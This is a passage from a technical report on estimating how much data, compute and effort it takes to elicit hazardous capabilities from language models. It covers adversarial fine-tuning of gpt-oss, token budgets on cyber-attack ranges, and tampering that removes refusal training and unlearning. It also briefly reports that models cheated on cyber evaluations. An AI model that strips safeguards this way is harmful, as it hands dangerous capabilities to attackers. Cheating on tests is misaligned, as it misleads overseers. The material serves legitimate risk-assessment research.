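The curves might differ because of the tasks themselves rather than the model's prior knowledge. To test this, the researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written in operator notation, and then measured how much information it needed to learn the target task. The information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape. As a control, they randomly shuffled the correct answers, and EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing to learn.

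This is good evidence for the causal claim, since the target task stayed the same and only the model's preparation changed. It is less clear how well the method works on a model whose knowledge nobody has arranged in advance. Such a model may have mastered some parts of a long task and never seen others, which could make the combined curve hard to interpret. *Bits That Count* only claims to identify which of the two kinds of learning predominates.

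### Counting trained parameters

The number of weights that have to change also measures the missing information. Fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's weights, usually billions, but engineers often freeze the original weights and train a much smaller set of added numbers, called an adapter. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If a very small adapter works nearly as well as full fine-tuning, the training can't have added much information.

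*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, trained very small numbers of randomly chosen parameters and measured how much this closed the gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If the pre-trained model scores 30 and the fine-tuned one 80, for example, a score of 55 closes half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap, and training between thousands and tens of thousands closed 95 per cent. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed. The result held across task formats, subject areas, model families and sizes, including for reasoning models and with larger inference budgets.

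Because the researchers picked the parameters at random, a better choice might need fewer, so the paper describes its figures as upper bounds. Going from half of the gap closed to 95 per cent takes about a hundred times as many parameters as closing the first half. The number of parameters needed to reach a hazard threshold would therefore depend heavily on where in the gap the threshold lies, and even full fine-tuning on the same data might not reach it.

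In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model of about 7.6 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Training 13 parameters raised the model's accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent. At 16 bits each, those parameters take up 26 bytes. With 120 parameters, accuracy reached 95 per cent.

These results depended on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program marks them right or wrong. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate written solutions instead, it reached only 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Their explanation is that a written solution contains much besides the method, such as the writer's phrasing, and the model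 has no way to separate out the parts that matter. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit, but that bit is entirely about the task. The number of parameters needed therefore depends partly on the training method, as EDL does.

The 15-point gain needs to be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the same paper's table of harder maths tests uses baselines from another team's work, which put the untrained model at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K. From that baseline, a 13-parameter update trained on harder problems gained only 3.6 points, so much of the 15-point gain may come from how testers pose the questions and read the answers. Second, Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, which would help to explain why Qwen models needed fewer parameters than Llama models of comparable size.

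Donoway and colleagues connect parameters to bits by dividing EDL by the number of trained parameters. In the companion experiments, an adapter fell behind full fine-tuning once it had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation, or more than about 1 bit per parameter in teaching. They have no theory yet to explain these limits. An engineer could use the limits to tell when an adapter is too small and a poor result therefore reflects the adapter rather than the model.

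### The shortest program that does the task

Examples, prompts and adapters are all ways of adding information to a model, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues put them on one scale. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that score:

C(T, δ) = the smallest length(P) for which score(P) ≥ δ.

For school maths, a self-contained program would have to handle ordinary English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional complexity C(T, δ | θ) is the same minimum length when the program can also use a model's weights θ, which are not counted in its length. A short program can then do the task by loading the model and adding a few instructions. The difference, C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ), is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

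Nobody can compute these quantities in general. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run forever, with no general method for telling in advance which ones will. Researchers can still find a program that works, which proves that the true complexity is no greater than that program's length. A short program is therefore solid evidence that the model needs little additional information to gain the ability, but failing to find one leaves the question open.

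Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for three kinds of short program. The first contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, the second contained a finished adapter, and the third contained a compressed prompt. They did not count Python or the software libraries a program loaded, including those that run language models, toward its length. They tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, on school maths, English-to-French translation and instruction following.

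Straight after pre-training, the three models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on the maths problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2 per cent. Most of that program was probably the script, because prompting scripts take up 3,704 bits before any prompt is added. The task information itself may be well under 100 bytes. Differences of a few thousand bits between programs also mean little, because using another programming language could add or remove that much.

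A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image file, raised the same model's score to 78.4 per cent. It was about 275 times as long as the previous program and added another six points. Even the largest programs did not improve on this score substantially.

Those two numbers help with an older dispute over the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the claim that a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that later training merely brings it to the surface. Critics objected that on many tasks performance keeps improving with far more fine-tuning than the hypothesis would suggest. The two observations are compatible because a fairly good score can take very few bits and a slightly better one many more. If the hazard threshold on some task were 70 per cent, a program of a few hundred bytes would be enough for this model to reach it. If the threshold were 78 per cent,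 the shortest known program would be hundreds of times longer.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues showed that retraining only a model's output layer gives programs that are both longer and less accurate than the best alternatives. Another group had argued that maths reasoning is more than superficial because this method did not produce good scores. They had attributed the method's limits to the task.

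The complexity also depends on which stage of the model's development is the starting point. With random weights, no program got Olmo3 7B above 1.1 per cent on school maths. After pre-training, the best score was 67.6 per cent, but reaching it took a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best maths score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits made almost no difference. The paper's conclusion describes this as "less than a kilobyte", although 10,000 bits is 1.25 kilobytes.

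The gigabyte figure is probably far too high. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights, which take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the program presumably contains the entire retrained model. But the full set of maths training data is only about 3.75 megabytes when compressed. A program that held the data and repeated the training should in principle reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. The collapse after post-training also has a simpler explanation, which the paper acknowledges. The developers had included training data for both the maths and the instruction-following tests in post-training, so they had already supplied part of the missing information.

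### Why few bits can still mean a lot of work

Suppose a file is locked with a password of eight random keyboard characters, which takes up eight bytes. There are about 6 × 10¹⁵ possible passwords, so someone making a million guesses a second would need 97 years on average to find the right one. Someone who already has it can open the file in a few seconds. The task complexity of opening the file is eight bytes in both cases.

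Task complexity counts the bits in the finished program but not the search that produced it, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues state. The search for their maths programs could use 395,000 practice problems and included trials of many settings, none of which count towards the 4,358 bits.

The 26-byte update also took many attempts to find. Morris and colleagues trained on about 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, and went through the set three times, for a total of about 90,000 attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. They also tried seven learning rates (a setting for how large each adjustment is) with three random starts each. If every combination got a full run, a single update size took 21 runs and about 1.9 million attempts.

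A sufficiently low bit count does guarantee a short search, because b bits allow at most 2ᵇ candidates. With ten bits and a one-minute test, the search takes at most about 17 hours. With twenty bits and a one-hour test, it takes up to 120 years on one machine, or about six weeks on a thousand. The 13 parameters contain 208 bits, which allow 4 × 10⁶² combinations, too many to try one by one.

Training worked anyway because partial success shows which way to adjust the model. A wrong password gives no hint of how close it was, but a batch of maths attempts, some right and some wrong, shows which kinds of reasoning to reinforce. Morris and colleagues give the useful information per problem as k · H(R), where k is the number of attempts and H(R) is the uncertainty about whether an attempt will succeed. Each attempt yields up to 0.8 bits at a success rate of 76 per cent, about 0.011 bits at one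 success in a thousand, and nothing at zero. So this kind of training gets no information from a model that never succeeds at a hazardous task, even if a tiny update would make it succeed. The actor would first have to find easier practice tasks or a source of correct answers.

A small update is sometimes cheap to find. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train LoRA adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their best version solved 43.33 per cent of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, an improvement of more than 20 per cent. Training and evaluating it cost $9, by their estimate 260 times less than existing models built on the same base. LoRA adapters for models of this kind usually have millions of parameters, so the update was very cheap to produce even though it was probably many thousands of times larger than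 26 bytes.

EDL also measures how much a model learns from an example, but not how much effort the example took to make. Anyone can download a public set of maths problems for free, while a specialist might need weeks to produce one correct worked example of a rare laboratory technique. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, though it found that a few were often enough to bring out abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden.

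A bit count can also overstate the effort, since a fully retrained model fills gigabytes but someone copying it only has to download it. The count therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the hours or money required. It is more useful for diagnosing why a model fails, which suggests what kind of work would be needed.

### From school maths to hazardous tasks

All the tasks named in these papers are harmless, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to unsafe ones. They reason that if a model contains little information about an unsafe task, releasing its weights does not make that task easier. They did not carry out such a measurement, and it would be hard to do. It requires estimating the task's complexity without any model, which they say is difficult even for ordinary tasks. Subtracting one upper bound from another also gives a number that is neither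 an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

School maths may be an unusually easy case because the internet is full of worked problems, and models are often trained on more of them during post-training. Hazardous material is rarer, and some developers remove it from the training data, so a model's knowledge of it could be patchy. The model might then have to be taught the material, which takes much more information. But a hazardous task can also consist mostly of ordinary chemistry or programming that the model already knows well, and then a few examples could be enough. We can't tell from the published figures which case applies to a particular task.

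Measurement also gets harder. A program can mark a maths answer instantly, but a laboratory plan may have many acceptable versions, and a model's loss on one expert's text partly reflects the expert's choice of words. Averages can also hide a critical step. Donoway and colleagues show that learning a rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of the questions improves the average by only π × Δ. If one step accounts for 1 per cent of the test and learning it saves 5 bits there, the average improves by only 0.05 bits, though that might be the only improvement that matters to someone stuck at that step.

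The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters where sizes are given. On the same school maths problems, Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95 per cent of their best performance. If that also holds for hazardous tasks, the figures from small models would overstate how much information a leading model lacks.

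## Measuring effort in computing, money and working hours

A bit count can show that a model already has most of what a task needs, but not how much computing, money or working time an actor would need to supply the rest. Researchers can measure that effort directly by giving a team or an automated search program a fixed budget to improve the model on a proxy task. They record the best score at each level of effort and look for the budget at which the score passes the hazard threshold.

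### How a budgeted attempt works

The team first divides the proxy tasks into two groups, one for practice and one for the final scoring. Without this split, the model could pass by memorising answers.

Suppose a team's best score is 20 out of 100 after it has spent $100, 35 after $1,000, 55 after $10,000 and 65 after $100,000. If the threshold is 60, the team crossed it between $10,000 and $100,000. A straight line between those two results on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase in spending covers the same distance, puts the crossing at about $32,000. The least possible effort may be lower, since the team may have missed a better method. If the team had run out of money at a score of 55, the experiment would have shown only that this team failed with $10,000.

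One team's curve also gives little indication of how much luck affected the result. Repeating the whole attempt with other teams is affordable when a program does the work and a run costs a few dollars, but very expensive when specialists work for several months.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) separates the computing an attacker uses to improve a model beforehand from the computing used to run it. If the improvement takes f units of computing and each use takes c, then n uses take f + n·c. Anyone who receives a copy of the improved model avoids f but still needs c for each use. A model that needs a lot of preparation and a model that needs a lot of computing per task can therefore require the same total from the first actor, yet spread very differently afterwards.

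### Eight GPU-hours on a hacking test

Wei and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker 8 hours on an H100, a processor (GPU) that data centres use for AI work. This cost less than $36 at the rental price they used. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on InterCode CTF, a set of problems from a "capture the flag" competition for high-school students. In each problem, the model has to exploit a weakness in a program or file to find hidden text. The researchers removed ten problems that nobody could solve, then used 54 for practice and 36 for scoring.

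They tried five ways of spending the budget:

- more attempts at each problem
- more steps within each attempt
- rewriting the instructions after each failure
- training the model further on its own successful attempts
- redesigning the scaffolding

The attacker got no help from a human expert or a stronger model. The model itself proposed the new instructions and scaffolding.

The starting score was 58 per cent. Rewriting the instructions worked best, raising the score within the budget to above 81 per cent, a relative improvement of more than 40 per cent. Allowing more attempts or more steps also helped a lot.

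Part of this gain comes from extra attempts, because the starting score allows one attempt per problem and the improved score allows several. If the model had the same 58 per cent chance on every problem, a second attempt alone would raise the score to 82 per cent. Real problems vary in difficulty, so a second attempt adds less than that, but the comparison still combines the effect of improving the attacker with the effect of allowing more attempts.

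A live system may lock an attacker out after a few failures, so Wei and colleagues drew separate curves for attackers who get only one attempt. Because these attackers have to improve the model beforehand, which takes a good deal of computing, a small budget achieved less than it did with repeated attempts.

The further training shows how these two situations can conflict. The researchers trained the model on 33 successful attempts it had produced in one run through the practice problems. Five passes over these attempts made it better at the scoring problems too. With ten passes, it did better on single attempts at the practice problems, but its attempts became more alike, so making many attempts helped it less.

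The $36 covers only computing. At $100 an hour, the wage assumed in the earlier thought experiment, a day of an engineer's work would cost $800, more than twenty times as much. Wei and colleagues have published their code, so someone repeating their work could avoid most of that cost. The result is somewhat optimistic because the team chose the best setting for each approach using the same problems that produced the scores. A real attacker would have to choose a setting in advance or pay to try several.

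The experiment shows that a score can rise a lot for very little money when the model is only moderately good at a task and success is easy to recognise. It doesn't give an unlocking effort, because the researchers set no hazard threshold, and high-school problems would be a poor basis for one.

### OpenAI's attempt on gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues studied more dangerous subjects and assumed a much richer attacker. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the team tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out the third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was too far from a dangerous level for further training to matter.

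In both fields, the researchers continued the model's reinforcement learning with the same internal software OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. For biology, they trained it to search the web and to answer instead of refusing, using public, in-house and AI-generated questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on the 264 hacking problems mentioned earlier.

They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse.

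On OpenAI's four biology tests, the trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It was very good at written questions but scored below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where the expert level on one test was 54 per cent, although the researchers had built training material for that weakness. The non-profit SecureBio ran four further tests, on which the trained model scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

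Training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level hacking problems rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 did at least as well as the trained model on every test. Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model imitate successful solutions and choose among several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points. The browser also helped little. The model didn't try it in 74 per cent of attempts and found something helpful with it in only 4 per cent.

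OpenAI's "High" level in biology requires a model to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields. Since the trained gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall, Wallace and colleagues treated it as below High too, which contributed to the decision to release it. They based this conclusion on the comparison with o3, not on a score at which High begins, so even a complete curve of score against effort would not have shown how much effort it takes to reach High.

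For most tests, the study gives only the scores before and after a single training effort. One chart shows a biology score rising past the expert level during training, but it measures effort in training steps, which have no stated price. The main text doesn't give the computing or staff hours OpenAI used. The seven-figure dollar sum is what the researchers assumed an attacker could afford, though readers could easily mistake it for the cost of the experiment.

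It's unclear from this whether ten times the effort would have changed the result. The researchers list several things that might have, including more data collected by specialists, more elaborate scaffolding, and further pre-training on documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't train the other open-weight models the same way, so those models' worst-case scores are probably too low.

The comparison is also dated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. An attacker today would probably start from one of these newer models.

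### Letting the model work for longer

An actor can also spend effort by giving an unaltered model more tokens to work with. AISI has measured this on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The simulated network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

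According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, in April 2026. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could be due to chance. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which the earlier version had failed.

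AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no complete attacks by any model.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked whether such curves flatten. They measured how fast the score was still rising at the largest budget B:

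g = [score(B) − score(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

The gain per tenfold increase in tokens, g, is the gain from the last doubling divided by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3). If a model completes 60 per cent of the steps with 50 million tokens and 63 per cent with 100 million, g is about 10 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues called a curve flat if g was below 1 point.

By this measure, three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview. The newer version had stopped improving at a high level, without completing every step on every attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, had stopped improving because it seemed unable to get any further.

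When there are few attempts, a single lucky step is enough for a curve to count as rising in the test for flatness. Five attempts at 32 steps each make 160 steps in all, so one additional completed step raises the average by 0.6 points and g by about 2.

On AISI's set of 71 shorter hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. In an earlier AISI experiment, about 8 per cent of tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. AISI also converts these scores into a time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task takes a human 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. But a larger budget can turn failure into success. GPT-5.5 solved five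 of those six long tasks every time with 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

### How quickly the token bill grows

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular, reports that a model's success rate rises by about the same amount each time its token budget doubles. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, reaching 60 per cent would take another 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. Each gain of the same size therefore costs more than the last, but the early ones are cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive one.

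Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. If twenty attempts cost $10 each and four succeed, each success costs $50. This figure is high when the token limit is so low that almost every attempt gets cut off. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the additional tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a natural estimate of what an attacker who can keep trying would pay for a success.

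Newer models can also lower the cost. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, reports that successful attempts cost substantially less with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. Most of the medium and hard problems remained unsolved, and the price of a successful attempt doesn't include the cost of those failures.

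More tokens don't help equally with every kind of task. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much larger budgets than public tests usually allow and averaged the improvement:

| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
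| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in software partly reflect budgets that were already large. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where the usual budget is tiny and raising it more than 600-fold still brought almost no gain. Similarly, Wallace and colleagues found that having many copies of gpt-oss answer a multiple-choice biology test independently and taking the most common answer didn't raise the score.

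AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. An experiment by McFadyen and colleagues supports this. They let models submit more than one answer to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. When the models were told after each submission whether it was correct, the extra submissions raised the score by 25.2 points. Without that feedback, the gain was 9.3 points, even though the researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was right.

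An attacker can usually tell from a computer system's response whether an attack worked. Testing a plan for a biological experiment means carrying it out in a laboratory, which takes materials and weeks of work. A token-budget curve measured with instant marking would therefore probably greatly understate the effort the biological task requires.

### Converting a gain into training computing

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed a common unit for improvements on different tests, because ten points on a maths test and ten points on a knowledge test may represent very different advances. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without it.

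To calculate the gain from a technique, a researcher measures the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C, applies the technique and measures the score again. The researcher then estimates C′, the amount of computing needed to train an ordinary model to the new score. The gain is C′/C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a fairly small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Training the underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. With its tools, it beat the much larger GPT-3, which had taken about 3.1 × 10²³, on tests of facts, maths and dates. So the gain was at least

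3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 21.

The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the number used in the original training. The gain was at least 7 on general questions, but there was none on translation, even though the model had a translation tool.

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The additional training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, though a few techniques made each answer about a hundred times more expensive. They took all the scores from other papers and have little confidence in any single figure. They also left out the cost of labour.

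The compute-equivalent gain measures how much a technique improves a model. The technique's cost is measured separately and matters more for unlocking effort. The gain still shows how much training spending the actor avoided. Someone who gets a twentyfold gain for a thousandth of the training cost has reached a level of capability that would otherwise have required a large company's budget.

The measure fails for many hazardous tasks. C′ can't be estimated if ordinary models score zero at every size anyone has trained. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for several kinds of scaffolding because the model couldn't do the task at all without the scaffolding.

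### How much the developer has already done

METR (2024) measured how much capability outsiders could add to a model after its developer had finished with it. It used 195 moderately easy tasks, such as fixing a server, building a small website or answering hard questions using the web. It allowed 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what an efficient solution should need.

Straight after pre-training, GPT-4 solved 5 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30 per cent. The gain, about 26 points before rounding, was roughly as large as the one METR saw when moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools and prompts, along with a second model trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38 per cent, but the additional 8 points were not statistically significant.

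METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act on its own. The 26 points may overstate the effect of post-training, because METR spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the pre-trained model. The 8 points may be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers, which allowed imitation of examples but no reinforcement learning.

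The gpt-oss study removed that restriction, and its cybersecurity results agree with METR's. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on cybersecurity tasks, and its own engineers, with full access to the weights, added only a few points. The biology scores improved more, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to removing refusals and adding the web browser. In both cases, the developer had already made much of the possible improvement before the study began.

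Later work has overturned one of METR's findings. In 2024 the scores had stopped rising by 500,000 tokens, so a larger inference budget seemed to offer no benefit. AISI and Irregular date the change in cyber tasks to models released from November 2025 onwards, which can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. A budget of 100 million tokens is 200 times METR's limit. Anyone estimating unlocking effort in early 2024 would have assumed that larger inference budgets could not improve a model further, but increasing them has since become one of the cheapest ways to do so.

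### Choices that change the result

The same model can look easy or hard to unlock depending on who tries. METR's simplest scaffolding did noticeably better than two popular public ones with the same version of GPT-4, so an actor who downloaded the public tools would have got a lower score for the same amount of computing. Working hours ought to capture some of this difference in skill, but they are the least well recorded kind of effort. METR describes its work on GPT-4 only as "nontrivial effort". Even researchers who count hours carefully would need to report what the people doing the work already knew, because an engineer who has done similar work may need a tenth of the time.

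OpenAI's team used its own training software, which outsiders don't have, so an outside group would probably need more time and money to get the same result. But a determined group might also work for much longer than OpenAI did before the release, and so might get a better result. The published scores are best read as what one very well-equipped team achieved in an unstated amount of time.

Researchers also have to decide when to stop. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and showing that it has. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running comparisons, because without it the newest models solve so many tasks that their time horizon can't be calculated. A fixed limit is reasonable for comparing models from year to year, but it will make an individual model look harder to unlock than it is. Stopping as soon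 as the score levels off is also risky, because a model may make no progress on a long task for millions of tokens and then complete several steps at once.

The choice of proxy can change the answer more than any of these. The same training took gpt-oss past the expert level on written biology questions but left it short of that level on laboratory procedures. The model would therefore count as easy to unlock if the proxy were the written questions, but a well-equipped team would have failed if it were the laboratory procedures. A proxy can also be easy to cheat on. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. To prevent cheating, Wallace and colleagues blocked websites with published solutions, and they saw none through the browser. Without such precautions, an experimenter could record that a model had crossed the threshold when it had only found the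 answer.

The measured price of a capability depends on whether failed training runs are counted. If a $1,000 run succeeds after nine failed runs at the same price, the first actor has paid $10,000 and has also spent working hours planning and inspecting all ten. Someone following published instructions would pay closer to $1,000. Both figures are useful, but a study that reports only the lower one understates the first actor's effort, by a factor of ten in this example.

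## How much effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards

In the gpt-oss study, much of the gain in biology came from training the model to answer questions it had been refusing. Refusal training is one of four common safeguards. Each leaves the model in a different state, so some take more effort to undo than others.

Refusal training leaves the hazardous knowledge in a model's weights, so someone who has the weights should be able to remove the refusals with a little more training.

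Unlearning is extra training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. If it works, an actor has to teach the model the material again, but if it only hides the knowledge, a small amount of training should bring it back.

With filtering, the developer acts earlier, deleting documents on a hazardous subject from the pre-training data so that the model never learns it. The actor then has to find suitable material and teach it to the model.

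External filters are separate programs that check the requests sent to a closed model and the answers it gives, without changing the model itself. They offer no protection once someone runs the weights on their own machine.

### Refusal training in open-weight models

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which ten training examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply with harmful requests. Newer open-weight models do not seem much harder to change.

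*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, all with at most 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and method, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. Every model scored above 0.74 under the method that made it most harmful.

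The program rejected any result that cut the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10 per cent. Without that condition, one model's general knowledge score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model in that state may comply with every request but give answers that are of little use.

In a preliminary test, a larger model was no safer than a smaller one. After training on 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 and the 8-billion version scored 0.83, where a higher score is less safe. Training on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a business that adapts a model to its own documents may remove a safeguard by accident.

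Hossain and colleagues also applied seven methods for making refusals more durable to three models. Most barely changed the harm scores, and two of the methods ruined the general abilities of the Llama models. After tuning, one method cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack of at most 64 training steps, in which only 2 per cent of the data was harmful. Against the full attack, no tuned method brought the score below 0.82. Such methods might help prevent the accidental loss of safeguards, but they add little to the effort needed to remove them on purpose.

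The benchmark records the worst result an attacker can reach, but gives only indirect evidence of the effort required. If most of the nine methods succeed on a model, an attacker needs little searching to find one that works. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that removing refusals from open-weight models is cheap and that basic techniques are enough. A summary of a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), says that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

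### Unlearning mostly hides the knowledge

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and measured the effect with a quiz on weapons-related biology. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25 per cent. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model. The table shows quiz scores for the original model and four of the methods, and a separate score for conversation quality.

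| Model | Quiz before attack, % | Best prompt attack, % | Best tampering, % | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

RR best balanced reducing hazardous knowledge against preserving general ability. Prompts alone never raised the hazardous-knowledge score above 28 per cent, so a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but tampering brought back nearly all of it.

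According to Che and colleagues, 16 steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo the best unlearning methods. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually based on a small batch of examples. Sixteen steps could hardly teach a model a field of biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights after unlearning. The methods had in effect suppressed it, much as refusal training does.

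TAR looks like the exception, but its conversation score shows that the model could barely hold a conversation.

### How small changes in a test overturned claims of durability

TAR had seemed much more promising in 2024, when *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presented it as the first method to stay robust under a rigorous set of attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The developers of another method, RepNoise, reported that their model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

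Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated both tests on the published models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The original RepNoise test involved no randomness, so every repeat gave the same result. They also shuffled the training data and ran the test five times. At two of the settings, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

They also repeated three of the attacks on TAR. Its developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the score on the biology quiz to about 45 per cent. They ran each attack five times, and the best run of each scored above 60 per cent, close to the original Llama model's score.

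The published results lay within the range of the repeats, so the developers had not misreported anything. But their results showed only what an attacker can achieve in one attempt. A real attacker can try five times and keep the best result, which takes little effort for models of this size.

Other small changes affected the results. Using a common public training program made the attacks more reliable. The first version of TAR scored about 25 per cent on the quiz in the standard question format, but more than 45 per cent, with no tampering, when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format. Both versions of TAR scored below 5 per cent on school maths, compared with 74 per cent for the undefended model.

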